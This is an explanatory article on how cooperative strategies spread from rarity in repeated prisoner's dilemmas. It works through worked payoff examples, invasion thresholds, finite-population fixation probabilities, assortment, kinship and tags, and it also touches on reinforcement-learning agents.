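# How cooperative strategies spread among learning agents when they start out rare

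## The dilemma, the population and what counts as rare

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how behaviour spreads through a population when the payoff of any one behaviour depends on what everybody else is doing. One of its oldest problems is cooperation, which in this field means giving up some of one's own payoff to benefit somebody else. Cooperators do well among other cooperators, but a lone cooperator repeatedly gives up payoff and gets nothing back. So it is not obvious how cooperation could have become common, even where it would persist once it was.

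Most of the theory concerns agents that each keep one strategy for life. Strategies spread because the agents that have them leave more offspring or attract more imitators. A program that learns by reinforcement (trial and error, with a numerical reward after each action) instead changes its own behaviour while the programs around it change theirs. It need not copy anyone or inherit anything, so results about copying and inheritance may not hold for it.

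### One round

The standard model is the donation game. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates pays a cost c, and the partner receives a benefit b, which is larger than c. A player who defects pays nothing and gives nothing. Take b = 3 and c = 1. Your payoff from one round is then:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 | −1 |
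| You defect | 3 | 0 |

If your partner cooperates, you get 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If your partner defects, you get 0 by defecting and lose 1 by cooperating. Defecting saves you the cost of 1 either way, and in a single round you can't affect your partner's choice. Your partner can reason the same way, so you both defect and get 0, although you could have had 2 each by cooperating. This kind of game is called a prisoner's dilemma. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2024), in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, note that mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

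In a large population whose members meet at random, if a share x cooperate, a cooperator earns 3x − 1 per round on average and a defector earns 3x. With 5% cooperating, these payoffs are −0.85 and 0.15. With 95% cooperating, they are 1.85 and 2.85. The cooperator earns 1 less in both cases, so in the one-round game the disadvantage of cooperating doesn't depend on how rare cooperators are. Rarity becomes an obstacle in its own right only when cooperators gain something from meeting each other that defectors do not. The most familiar way to create that gain is to let the same pair meet again.

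### Repeated rounds

After each round, a pair plays another with probability w, the continuation probability, so it plays 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, or ten when w = 0.9. With repeated rounds, a strategy can depend on what the partner did before. Four strategies come up often, and three numbers are enough to describe each.

| Strategy | Chance of cooperating in the first round | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
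|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always-cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | q, somewhere between 0 and 1 |

Two tit-for-tat players always cooperate and, at w = 0.9, earn 20 each on average. An always-defect player who meets tit-for-tat gets 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, while the tit-for-tat player loses 1. Two always-defect players get 0. Against a tit-for-tat partner, tit-for-tat therefore earns more than always defecting as long as 2/(1 − w) is larger than 3, which means w above 1/3, or above c/b in general. Glynatsi and colleagues find the same condition for a cooperative population to resist a single defector.

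But that condition applies to cooperation that already exists. In a population of defectors, almost every partner always defects, and against such a partner tit-for-tat gets −1 while always-defect gets 0. The number of tit-for-tat players needed for tit-for-tat to outscore always-defect depends on b, c and w.

Generous tit-for-tat helps players recover from mistakes. If one of two cooperating tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round while the first returns to cooperating, and they alternate defections until another accident interrupts them. Each then earns an average of 1 a round instead of 2. A player who sometimes lets a defection pass can end this cycle, but too much forgiveness makes defection advantageous. By the formula of Glynatsi and colleagues, q has to stay below 1 − c/(wb), which is about 0.63 at w = 0.9. When hardly anybody defects, players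 just under and well over that limit behave almost identically, so little keeps forgiveness below it. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, finds that his simulated populations typically lose cooperation because reciprocators drift into being too lenient.

### Copying and learning

In a fixed-trait model, an agent's strategy stays the same while it plays, and the population changes because strategies spread by reproduction or copying. The version that Glynatsi and colleagues use is typical. A hundred players meet in repeated games and collect payoffs. Then one player, picked at random, gets the chance to revise its strategy. With a small probability, the mutation rate, it takes up a random strategy from the whole range of possible ones. Otherwise it looks at another player, the role model, and copies that player's strategy with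 probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (role model's payoff − own payoff))).

The strength of selection, β, sets how strongly payoff differences affect copying. With β = 1, the probability that a player copies a role model is 73% if the role model's payoff is 1 higher than the player's, 50% if their payoffs are equal, and 27% if the role model's is 1 lower. Nowak uses the same kind of copying rule in populations of up to 100,000. Biologists can interpret copying as reproduction, with higher-payoff strategies leaving more descendants. Under either interpretation, a strategy that nobody has can appear only through mutation.

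In a population so large that luck averages out, the replicator equation describes the change: the growth rate of a strategy's share is proportional to the gap between its payoff and the population average. For the one-round donation game, with a share x of cooperators, this gives

dx/dt = −c × x(1 − x),

which is negative for every mix of the two types. Cooperation dies out from 5% and from 95% alike.

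A learning agent adjusts its policy, the rule that gives its chance of taking each action, based on its own rewards rather than by copying other agents. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, see this as an advantage over copying models, which require agents to know one another's strategies and payoffs even though they often could not.

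In Q-learning, an agent keeps a table that estimates the total reward it can expect from each action in each situation. After every round, it moves the estimate for the action it just took part of the way towards the reward it received plus the best future reward it now expects, which is usually discounted. The learning rate sets the size of that part. For example, ignoring future rewards, suppose an agent whose estimate for cooperating is 0 cooperates with a defector and loses 1. The estimate falls to −0.1 at a learning rate of 0.1, and to −0.5 at a rate of 0.5. The agent can learn tit-for-tat if its situation includes the partner's last move, but it cannot learn to reciprocate if the situation includes nothing about the partner.

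An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate might never find out that it was wrong about the others, so it has to explore by sometimes trying actions it rates lower. Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), compares two common methods. An ε-greedy agent picks at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it takes the lower-rated one 5% of the time, whether its estimates are 8 and 2 or 5.05 and 4.95. Under Boltzmann exploration, the chance of an action depends on its estimate, and a setting called the temperature controls how freely the agent explores. At a temperature of 1, the agent almost never takes the lower-rated action when the estimates are 8 and 2, but takes it nearly half the time when they are 5.05 and 4.95.

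Policy-gradient methods can do without a table of estimates. The policy is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, and the agent shifts those numbers in the direction that, on the evidence of recent play, raises its reward. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, study a very simple case. Each agent has a single chance x of cooperating, and after an episode of play it makes the actions it took more likely, in proportion to the rewards that followed. (They add c to all four payoffs of the donation game, so that none is negative; defecting still pays c more than cooperating.) The learning rate α here is the length of the step. On average, x changes at the rate

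dx/dt = 2α × x²(1 − x)² × (reward after cooperating − reward after defecting).

In a single round the bracket equals −c, so learners drop cooperation just as copiers do. But the change is about 28 times slower at x = 5% than at x = 50%, partly because an agent that rarely cooperates has little experience of cooperating to learn from. Cooperation would also rise slowly from such a low level if the rewards came to favour it.

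Repetition alone does not make learning agents cooperate. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, gave each of 2,500 simulated agents two adjustable numbers, its chance of cooperating after a partner cooperated and its chance after a partner defected. Agents could therefore closely approximate both tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat. Wolfe and Plotkin set b at twice c and spread the starting strategies evenly over the whole range. Each agent then adjusted its strategy in the direction that most improved its own payoff against the rest. The population ended at always-defect when all the agents had the same learning rate, but not when the rates varied from agent to agent.

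### Two populations with the same average

A 5% cooperation rate can describe two different populations. In a split population, 5% of the agents always cooperate and the rest always defect. In a uniform population, every agent cooperates with probability 5% in every round. The initial frequency of cooperators, meaning the share of agents that start with a cooperative strategy, is 5% in the split population and zero in the uniform one, where every agent usually defects.

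The uniform population arises naturally when a group of ε-greedy learners with ε = 0.1 have all learned that defecting pays, since they then cooperate only when they explore.

The two populations look the same in a single round between random pairs. In each, both players cooperate in 0.25% of pairs, exactly one cooperates in 9.5%, and neither does in the remaining 90.25%. They differ over ten rounds. In the split population, one pair in 400 consists of two cooperators, who both cooperate in every round. In the uniform population, the chance that a given pair does this is about one in 10²⁶. Past cooperation also predicts future cooperation only in the split population, where a partner who has just cooperated is certain to do it again. In the uniform population, that partner is as likely to defect next time as anyone else. Cooperators in the split population could, in principle, find each other,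 while the uniform population has no consistent cooperators.

Much of the older theory does not make this distinction. According to *The Effect of a Random Drift on Mixed and Pure Strategies* (2007), the general assumption is that it makes no difference whether a given share of a population always cooperates or everybody cooperates with that probability. Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026), in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*, point out that deterministic evolutionary game theory does not separate the two cases. Their example is the Hawk-Dove game, in which animals contest a resource and each either fights or gives way. A stable level of 50% fighting can arise because every animal fights half the time, or because half the animals always fight and half never do. The replicator equation in its usual form tracks only the overall level of fighting.

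In finite populations, chance affects the two cases differently. Nunn and colleagues studied a Hawk-Dove game in which animals that sometimes fought and sometimes did not competed with pure fighters and pure non-fighters. Random drift favoured the mixers, but the pure types could still take over, with a probability that did not shrink to zero however large the population was. Hawk-Dove is not a prisoner's dilemma, since each action does better when it is rare, so this result does not show which of the two cases is better for cooperation in the donation game. It does show that populations with the same average behaviour can evolve differently.

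When the game repeats, the average rate of cooperation can also understate how many agents are willing to cooperate. Suppose the 5% play tit-for-tat instead of always cooperating. They cooperate once with each defector they meet and then stop, so at w = 0.9 only about 0.7% of all moves in the population are cooperative, even though 5% of agents would keep cooperating with any partner who did the same.

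Many populations of learners start somewhere between split and uniform, and cooperation is not always rare at the start. Russell and colleagues begin some runs with agents scattered between 0 and 1 and others with every agent at exactly 0.5. The average is a half in both, but the population variance, or spread among the agents, differs and considerably affects what the learners go on to do.

How, if at all, does cooperation become common from either starting point? In a split population, the few cooperators must either do well enough that others copy them or change what the others learn. In a uniform population, some agent must first become a cooperator.

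## When a few cooperators can gain ground among defectors

If players meet at random, a single tit-for-tat player in a very large population where everyone else always defects will meet only defectors. It earns less than they do, so its strategy is copied less often than theirs and disappears. A higher continuation probability doesn't help, because further rounds with a defector are worth 0 to both players.

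### Invasion and evolutionary stability

A rare strategy invades a population if it earns more there than the residents do, so that its share grows. To say exactly when a population resists, write E(A, B) for the payoff that a player of strategy A expects from all its rounds with a player of strategy B. In a very large population with random meetings, a resident strategy B is evolutionarily stable against A if either

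1. E(B, B) > E(A, B), or
2. E(B, B) = E(A, B) and E(B, A) > E(A, A).

While strategy A is rare, almost every partner plays B, so whether A spreads depends first on how well A and B each do against B. How well they do against A matters only if they do equally well against B.

Always-defect meets the first condition against tit-for-tat because it scores 0 against itself, while tit-for-tat scores −1 against it. Tit-for-tat also meets the condition against always-defect, since at w = 0.9 it scores 20 against itself, while always-defect scores 3 against it. A small enough minority of either strategy fails in a population of the other, so the outcome depends on how many of each there are at the start.

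An evolutionarily stable strategy, without further qualification, is stable against every possible rival. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) points out that the repeated game has no such strategy. Always-defect is stable against a few tit-for-tat players, but not against every sequence of newcomers.

### The threshold

Suppose a share x of the population plays tit-for-tat and everyone else always defects. Their average payoffs are:

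- tit-for-tat: x(b − c)/(1 − w) − (1 − x)c
- always-defect: xb

Setting the two equal and solving for x gives the threshold above which tit-for-tat earns more:

x* = c(1 − w) / (w(b − c)).

For b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, the threshold share of tit-for-tat players is 0.1/1.8, or 1/18, which is about 5.6%. Comparing payoffs with each type of partner gives the same number. With a tit-for-tat partner, a tit-for-tat player gets 20 and a defector gets 3, so playing tit-for-tat gains 17. With a defecting partner, a tit-for-tat player gets −1 and a defector gets 0, so playing tit-for-tat loses 1. The gain and the loss balance when defectors outnumber tit-for-tat players by 17 to 1.

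When 5% of players use tit-for-tat, they average 0.05 and defectors average 0.15, so tit-for-tat loses ground. As it becomes rarer, its players meet each other less often, the gap widens and the strategy dies out. At 6%, the averages are 0.26 and 0.18, so tit-for-tat spreads. Its players then meet each other more often, and their advantage grows until everyone plays tit-for-tat. Growth is slow at first. Under the replicator equation, getting from 6% to 50% takes more than three times as long as getting from 10% to 50%.

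Longer relationships lower the threshold steeply, from 50% at w = 0.5 to about 17% at w = 0.75 and 0.5% at w = 0.99. But it never reaches zero, so a single mutant in an infinite population always starts below it. Axelrod and Hamilton proposed that cooperators could overcome this by arriving in clusters, which is a form of assortment. Cooperators can also get past the threshold when players meet entirely at random.

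### Crossing it by chance

The replicator equation leaves out chance. In a finite population, a tit-for-tat player with a poor payoff can still leave several copies by chance, and those copies can then benefit from meeting each other. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, calculated how likely tit-for-tat is to take over the population this way.

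In their model, one of N players reproduces at each step, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. Fitness is 1 − s + s × average payoff, where s is the intensity of selection. At s = 0, payoffs don't affect fitness, and at s = 1, fitness equals payoff. If no further mutants appear, one strategy eventually takes over the population. The fixation probability, ρ, is the chance that a strategy starting with a single player takes over. For a neutral mutant, one that does as well as the residents, ρ is 1/N, because each of the N players is equally likely to be the ancestor of the entire future population.

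For tit-for-tat among defectors, let f(i) be the fitness of a tit-for-tat player and g(i) that of a defector when there are i tit-for-tat players. Then

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σ g(1)g(2)…g(k) / f(1)f(2)…f(k)),

where the sum runs over k from 1 to N − 1. While tit-for-tat players are too few, each g/f is larger than 1, which increases the sum and makes takeover less likely. Past the threshold, the ratios fall below 1 and later terms soon become negligible. At b = 3, c = 1, w = 0.9 and s = 0.1, the formula and its extension to larger starting groups give these chances of a takeover by tit-for-tat:

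| Tit-for-tat players at the start | Population of 100 | Population of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4.4% | 0.07% |
| 2% | 9% | 4% |
| 5% | 27% | 37% |
| 10% | 59% | 97% |

Luck can make a group succeed from below the threshold or fail from above it. It matters less in larger populations, where the results come closer to the replicator equation's. This hurts a lone mutant's chances most, because the threshold is a share of the population, so the number of players needed grows with population size. Tit-for-tat needs 7 players to outscore defectors in a population of 100, 57 in a population of 1,000 and 557 in a population of 10,000. In the population of 10,000, a single mutant's chance of taking over is less than one in a trillion.

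In the population of 100, the mutant's 4.4% is more than four times the neutral chance of 1%, even though it starts out with a lower payoff than anyone else. Nowak and colleagues studied games like this one, where each strategy is the best reply to itself. They found that if selection is weak and the population is large, a mutant beats the neutral chance (ρ > 1/N) whenever x* is below one third. Under this one-third law, the mutant strategy has to outscore the resident one when a third of the population plays it. At that point in the example, tit-for-tat averages 6 and always-defect averages 1, so tit-for-tat meets this condition. It would do so at any w above 0.6, which corresponds to an average of two and a half rounds.

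In a very large population, the law holds only if selection is very weak. At s = 0.1 it fails in the population of 1,000, where a tit-for-tat mutant's fixation probability is 0.07%, below the neutral 0.1%, even though x* is well below a third. Nowak and colleagues show that for any fixed s above zero, the fixation probability goes to zero as the population grows. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) gives an example with s = 1 and a threshold of 22%, in which the mutant beats the neutral chance only in populations of 10 to 76. Very small populations are also bad for cooperation, because when you have only a few competitors, a benefit to one of them noticeably worsens your own relative position.

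Nowak and colleagues therefore define stability differently for finite populations: a single mutant must have lower fitness than the residents, and its fixation probability must be below 1/N. Always-defect meets both conditions against tit-for-tat in the population of 1,000, but only the first in the population of 100.

To estimate how long this route would take, suppose one birth in 10,000 produces a tit-for-tat mutant, and count N births as a generation in a population of N. In the population of 100, a mutant appears every 100 generations and about one in 23 takes over, so the average wait is around 2,250 generations. In the population of 1,000, mutants appear ten times as often, but only about one in 1,500 takes over, so the average wait is nearly 15,000 generations. The advantage over a neutral mutant can also be much smaller than in this example. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies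 of direct reciprocity* reports a fixation probability of 0.013 for a tit-for-tat mutant among 100 defectors, compared with 0.01 for a neutral mutant.

### Indirect invasion

Once everyone plays tit-for-tat, a lone defector has practically no chance of taking over in any of these populations. But a player who always cooperates does exactly as well as the rest, because nobody defects, so always-cooperate can become more common purely by drift. If it becomes common enough, defectors can spread by exploiting the unconditional cooperators. García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion, in which a neutral mutant allows a third strategy to invade that could not have done so by itself.

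In the example, a rare defector gets 3 from a tit-for-tat partner and 30 from an unconditional cooperator, while everyone else gets 20 from each other. The defector therefore earns more than the others once unconditional cooperators make up more than 17/27 of the population, or about 63%. This matches the limit on forgiveness for generous tit-for-tat because a defector gets the same average payoff whether every partner forgives 63% of defections or 63% of partners forgive all of them.

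Indirect invasion can also lead from defection to cooperation. García and van Veelen's example begins with suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Among defectors it never cooperates, so it too is neutral and can spread by drift. This lets in a player who cooperates in the first two rounds and copies its partner afterwards. A suspicious partner copies the newcomer's first cooperative move, so the two cooperate from the second round on. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, the newcomer gets 17 against a suspicious partner and loses 1.9 against a defector. It can invade once suspicious players make up about 10% of the population.

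This indirect path is much easier than the direct one in a large population. A neutral mutant's chance of growing from one player to m players is 1/m, so a suspicious mutant's chance of reaching 10% is about one in ten in a population of 100, one in 100 in a population of 1,000 and one in 1,000 in a population of 10,000. Across the same populations, a tit-for-tat mutant's chance of succeeding directly falls from 4.4% to less than one in a trillion. But the indirect path requires a second mutant of the right kind to appear while the suspicious players are still common. It also requires players to make their moves without error, because a suspicious player lowers its own payoff when it returns a defector's accidental cooperation.

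García and van Veelen used simulations to check whether populations move this way. Their strategies are finite automata, which choose a move according to their current state and change state according to the partner's move. An automaton can have any number of states, so a sequence of mutations can turn any automaton into any other. Runs typically begin with everyone defecting. Each payoff is 1 higher than in the donation game used here, w is 0.75, and the mutation rate is one in 10,000. Populations of 512 and 1,024 moved back and forth between defection and cooperation. In their earlier work with the same method, indirect invasions made up more than 80% of the transitions in populations above 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

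But cooperation that is easily established this way can also be easily lost. García and van Veelen show that in a game with enough rounds and no restriction on strategies, every equilibrium has some path of neutral mutants leading away from it. More complicated strategies don't prevent this, because the proof covers every deterministic strategy. Cooperation can last a long time, but not indefinitely.

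### From tit-for-tat to more forgiving strategies

Tit-for-tat is easier to establish than most cooperative strategies because it loses so little to defectors. At w = 0.9, it loses 1 to a defector, and the defector gets 3. Generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3, which forgives one defection in three, loses an average of 4, and the defector gets 12. Generous tit-for-tat therefore needs a third of the population to outscore always-defect, while tit-for-tat needs 5.6%. Once defectors are scarce, however, generous players do better than tit-for-tat players because they recover from mistakes.

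Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found this succession in simulations published in 1992 as *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations*. They started with a mixture of strategies that respond to the partner's last move, and let players make errors. Tit-for-tat enabled cooperation to spread, but generous tit-for-tat, which forgives about a third of defections, won in the end. García and van Veelen connect the result to the mixed starting population, since tit-for-tat does less well in a uniform one. According to an account of the work in Discover magazine, generous players need help from less generous ones, who then vanish. Sigmund says there that he doesn't want to give the impression that generous cooperation is the usual outcome.

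These simulations therefore explain what happens after a reciprocal strategy has gained a foothold, and why the first cooperative strategy to spread need not be the one that remains. They leave open how a single mutant can spread in a population made up entirely of defectors.

In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund ran longer simulations with mutation, and win-stay, lose-shift unexpectedly took over from generous tit-for-tat. This strategy repeats its last move if the partner cooperated and changes it if the partner defected. It is even worse than generous tit-for-tat at getting started, because it cooperates every other round against a defector. At w = 0.9 it needs 56% of the population to outscore always-defect. Its strength is defending cooperation. If it defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator, it gets a payoff of 3, repeats the move and keeps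 exploiting that partner. Always-cooperate is therefore not a neutral mutant and can't drift in as it does among tit-for-tat players. García and van Veelen note that defectors can still invade win-stay, lose-shift in some games.

### Cycles under continued mutation

If mutation never stops, a population repeatedly enters and leaves cooperation. In *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) studied a finite population with three strategies and found that it cycled from always-defect to tit-for-tat to always-cooperate and back to always-defect. When players make errors, the move from tit-for-tat to always-cooperate doesn't require random drift, because unconditional cooperators gain an advantage over tit-for-tat players by avoiding long rounds of retaliation.

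Although the population cycles, Imhof and colleagues found that, averaged over time, it could be almost entirely tit-for-tat. In the example population of 100, for instance, about one in 23 tit-for-tat mutants takes over from defectors, while one in 100 unconditional cooperators takes over from tit-for-tat. If the two kinds of mutant are equally rare, the population spends more than four times as long playing tit-for-tat as defecting. The unconditional cooperation stage is short because defectors quickly exploit it.

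Two later papers explain such cycles differently. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) explains mathematically how random fluctuations in a finite population produce the oscillations in the simulations of Imhof and colleagues. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) finds stable oscillations in a deterministic model with mutation, which has no such fluctuations, so cycles are not limited to small populations.

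More mutation can increase cooperation, even though every collapse of cooperation begins with a mutant. Most earlier work could not test the effect of frequent mutation because it assumed that mutations were so rare that each one succeeded or failed before the next appeared. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, dropped this assumption and found that mutation promotes cooperation when the game repeats indefinitely. The simulations in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* gave a similar result. In larger populations under stronger selection, cooperation was almost complete across a broad range of mutation rates and declined sharply only when mutation was very frequent. In populations of 500 and 1,000, the average spell of cooperation stayed the same or lengthened as the mutation rate rose, and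 shortened only at very high rates.

A likely reason is that mutation keeps a few defectors in the population. At w = 0.9, an unconditional cooperator loses 10 against a defector and a tit-for-tat player loses 1. The two strategies earn the same when there are no defectors, but if 1% of the population defects, tit-for-tat players earn 0.09 more on average. That small difference works against the drift towards leniency that lets defectors in.

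These results also depend on which mutants appear, as well as how many. Models commonly assume that a mutation is equally likely to produce any strategy. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) tried other plausible patterns, in which some strategies are harder to reach from others, and found less cooperation. If defectors rarely mutate into tit-for-tat or suspicious tit-for-tat, cooperation may take a very long time to emerge, even where either mutant would have a good chance of spreading. Learning agents have no such mutations, and what takes their place depends on the training method.

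## Assortment, or cooperators meeting each other more often than chance

The 5.6% threshold for tit-for-tat assumes that agents meet at random, so if 5% of the population plays tit-for-tat, everyone meets a tit-for-tat player 5% of the time. Few real populations mix so thoroughly. Relatives live near each other, neighbours deal mostly with neighbours, and whoever trains a set of programs can pair them in any way. If cooperators meet each other more often than chance, being rare is less of a disadvantage, and sometimes no disadvantage at all.

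### How much assortment one round needs

Assortment, written r, is the chance that a cooperator meets a cooperator minus the chance that a defector meets a cooperator. It is 0 when players meet at random and 1 when everyone meets only their own type. *The Algebra of Assortativity and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Bergstrom, 2001) analysed the prisoner's dilemma under this kind of matching.

If a share x of the population cooperates, r settles who meets whom, because every mixed pair contains one player of each type. A cooperator meets a cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a defector does so with probability (1 − r)x. Their average payoffs from one round are:

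- cooperator: b(r + (1 − r)x) − c
- defector: b(1 − r)x

The cooperator's payoff minus the defector's is rb − c, so unconditional cooperation spreads whenever

rb > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, r has to be above one third for cooperation to spread. Suppose r = 0.4 and 5% of players cooperate. Cooperators then meet each other 43% of the time and have an average payoff of 0.29, while defectors meet a cooperator 3% of the time and average 0.09. The gap of 0.2 would be the same if 95% cooperated, because it doesn't depend on x, the share of cooperators. This assumes that r stays the same as cooperators become rarer, which is roughly true of assortment by kinship but badly wrong for some kinds of assortment by visible signs.

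When agents differ in their probability of cooperating, r is the average increase in a partner's probability per unit increase in an agent's own. If every agent cooperates with probability 5%, the agents don't differ in this way, so no way of pairing them can help cooperation.

The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964 to explain why relatives help each other. In that rule r is genetic relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for cousins. Relatedness is a kind of assortment. If a rare gene makes its carriers cooperate, a carrier's full sibling also has it about half the time, because the carrier got it from one parent and the sibling had an even chance of inheriting the same copy. A non-carrier's sibling almost never has it, so r is 1/2. At b = 3 and c = 1, such a gene spreads if full siblings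 play each other, but not if half-siblings or cousins do. *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* sets out this connection for both genetic and cultural inheritance.

Kinship matters here only because it makes a cooperator's partner more likely to cooperate. Unrelated cooperators who met each other for some other reason would do just as well at the same r.

### Repetition combined with assortment

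Tit-for-tat needs far less assortment than unconditional cooperation because it loses so little to defectors. While tit-for-tat players are very rare, a share r of their partners also play tit-for-tat and the rest defect. Defectors hardly ever meet a tit-for-tat player, so they average about 0. Tit-for-tat therefore spreads from rarity if

r(b − c)/(1 − w) > (1 − r)c, which is the same as r > c(1 − w)/(b − wc).

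At w = 0.9, the condition becomes 20r > 1 − r, so r has to be above 1/21, or about 4.8%. In a single-round game, w is 0 and the condition is again r > c/b.

| Continuation probability (w) | Average number of rounds | Share of tit-for-tat needed with random meetings | Assortment needed by very rare tit-for-tat players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no share is enough | 33% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 20% |
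| 0.75 | 4 | 17% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.6% | 4.8% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

If r is above the value in the last column, cooperators can spread however rare they are at the start. A smaller r still lowers the threshold share they need. At w = 0.9, for example, an r of 3% lowers it from 5.6% to 2.1%.

Assortment is how the clusters that Axelrod and Hamilton described in 1981 work. A cluster is a group of tit-for-tat players who have a small part of their interactions with each other, but are too few to have much effect on the defectors around them. At w = 0.9, one interaction in 20 inside the cluster is enough for tit-for-tat to invade. Defectors can't invade tit-for-tat by clustering, because two defectors who meet get 0.

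A single mutant has no others of its kind to meet, so assortment begins only once the mutant has been copied. From then on, it matters a great deal in large populations. In the previous section's population of 10,000, an r of 5% raises a lone tit-for-tat mutant's chance of taking over from less than one in a trillion to more than 1%.

Without assortment, repeated games also leave cooperation open to indirect invasion by way of unconditional cooperators. Van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012), in *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, combined repeated games with assortment and allowed strategies of any complexity. They found that with only a small amount of assortment, natural selection favours high levels of cooperation by conditional strategies.

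The running example suggests why. With r at 5% and w at 0.9, selection alone can spread tit-for-tat among defectors, without luck or a neutral mutant that first makes invasion possible. Defectors can still invade cooperators, but only after drift brings unconditional cooperators to 67% of the population, instead of 63%. So the population should enter cooperation much more easily than it leaves. In a single-round game, an r of 5% would not be enough for cooperators to spread, because they need 33%.

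Reciprocity raises a cooperator's payoff by changing how its partners treat it, while assortment changes which partners it meets. When players meet at random, a tit-for-tat player meets other tit-for-tat players no more often than a defector does, but they keep cooperating with the tit-for-tat player and stop cooperating with the defector. Assortment works even for cooperators who treat every partner alike.

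### Neighbours and groups

Assortment can arise without players recognising each other. If offspring stay close to their parents, or people copy their neighbours, players with the same strategy end up side by side.

Paul Smaldino shows this with a simple simulation in the Cultural Evolution Society's *Unit 4*. Agents on a square grid play one round with each of their four neighbours, then copy the highest-scoring neighbour if it did better than they did. When half of the agents start as cooperators, placed at random, cooperation first falls because defectors exploit isolated cooperators. If c < b/4, the clumps of cooperators that formed by chance then start to grow. At the edge of a clump, a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours gets 2b − 4c and a defector touching one cooperator gets b, so the cooperator scores higher only if c < b/4. When c is between b/4 and b/2, cooperation shrinks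 but some usually survives. The running example, where c = b/3, is in this range.

In Smaldino's simulation, cooperators rarely increase when they start as a scattered 5% of the population. Only about 1.4% of them would have two or more cooperating neighbours, compared with 69% when half the population cooperates. Copying can increase assortment over time, but only if some cooperators start out clustered together. Assortment is also lost when agents move around. At c = b/5, where cooperation otherwise does well, randomly swapping the positions of a small fraction of agents each step eliminates cooperation.

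Tit-for-tat does better under the same conditions. When games last four rounds, c is 0.3b and one agent in ten changes places each step, it can invade from a starting share of 5%. It would need about 14% if partners were random and average payoffs decided the outcome. The small amount of assortment that remains despite the shuffling accounts for the difference.

Groups are another possible source of assortment, but cooperation doesn't spread just because it benefits a group. In a group of two, a pair of cooperators earns 4 in total, a mixed pair earns 2 and a pair of defectors earns 0, so pairs do better the more cooperators they contain. But if the pairs form at random, a cooperator still averages 1 less than a defector. Bergstrom (2002), in *Evolution of Social Behavior*, found that selfish behaviour also prevails in larger groups if they form at random and their founders reproduce according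 to their payoffs in a many-player prisoner's dilemma. Group benefits favour cooperation only if cooperators are concentrated in some groups more than chance would produce, which is again assortment. Groups of siblings meet this condition, but groups of strangers usually don't.

### When neighbours are also rivals

The condition rb > c leaves out local competition, which often comes with living close together. If places are limited, extra offspring in one family or neighbourhood have to displace somebody. When they displace other cooperators nearby, part of the benefit is lost.

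Let a be the share of displaced individuals who come from the helper's own neighbourhood, where cooperators are more common than elsewhere by r. One act of cooperation costs the helper c and gives the neighbour b, so it creates b − c extra offspring in total. A share a of these push out locals. Cooperation then spreads only if

rb − c − ar(b − c) > 0.

When all competition is with the wider population, a is 0 and the condition reduces to the earlier one. When all competition is local, the left side becomes −c(1 − r), which is negative for any r below 1, however large b is. At b = 3 and c = 1, the r that cooperators need rises from 1/3 with no local competition to 1/2 when half of the competition is local. So siblings who help each other and then compete mainly with each other can end up no better off.

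Local interaction alone doesn't guarantee that rare cooperators will spread, because the outcome also depends on how players are replaced. In 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues found that with weak selection, cooperators on a network can win if b/c exceeds the average number of neighbours. In their model, a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place. If instead a player from anywhere in the population reproduces first and its offspring replaces a neighbour, cooperation gains no advantage, even with the same network and payoffs.

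### Tags and fakes

Cooperators who aren't relatives or neighbours might still find each other by a visible sign, or tag, but only if people with the tag are more likely to cooperate. If people who wear red hats prefer each other's company but cooperate no more than other people, r is still 0.

Bergstrom also considered signs of a player's type that are informative but imperfect. These provide much less assortment when cooperators are rare. Suppose that all cooperators have a certain tag, 1% of defectors have it too, and players with the tag pair only with each other. When 5% of the population cooperates, 84% of tagged players are cooperators, and r is 0.83. When one in 1,000 cooperates, only 9% of tagged players are cooperators, and r is 0.09. So even a tag that is wrong about only 1% of defectors brings back a threshold. One-round cooperation at b = 3 and c = 1 gets enough assortment only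 if at least 0.5% of the population cooperates, while tit-for-tat at w = 0.9 would need about 0.05%.

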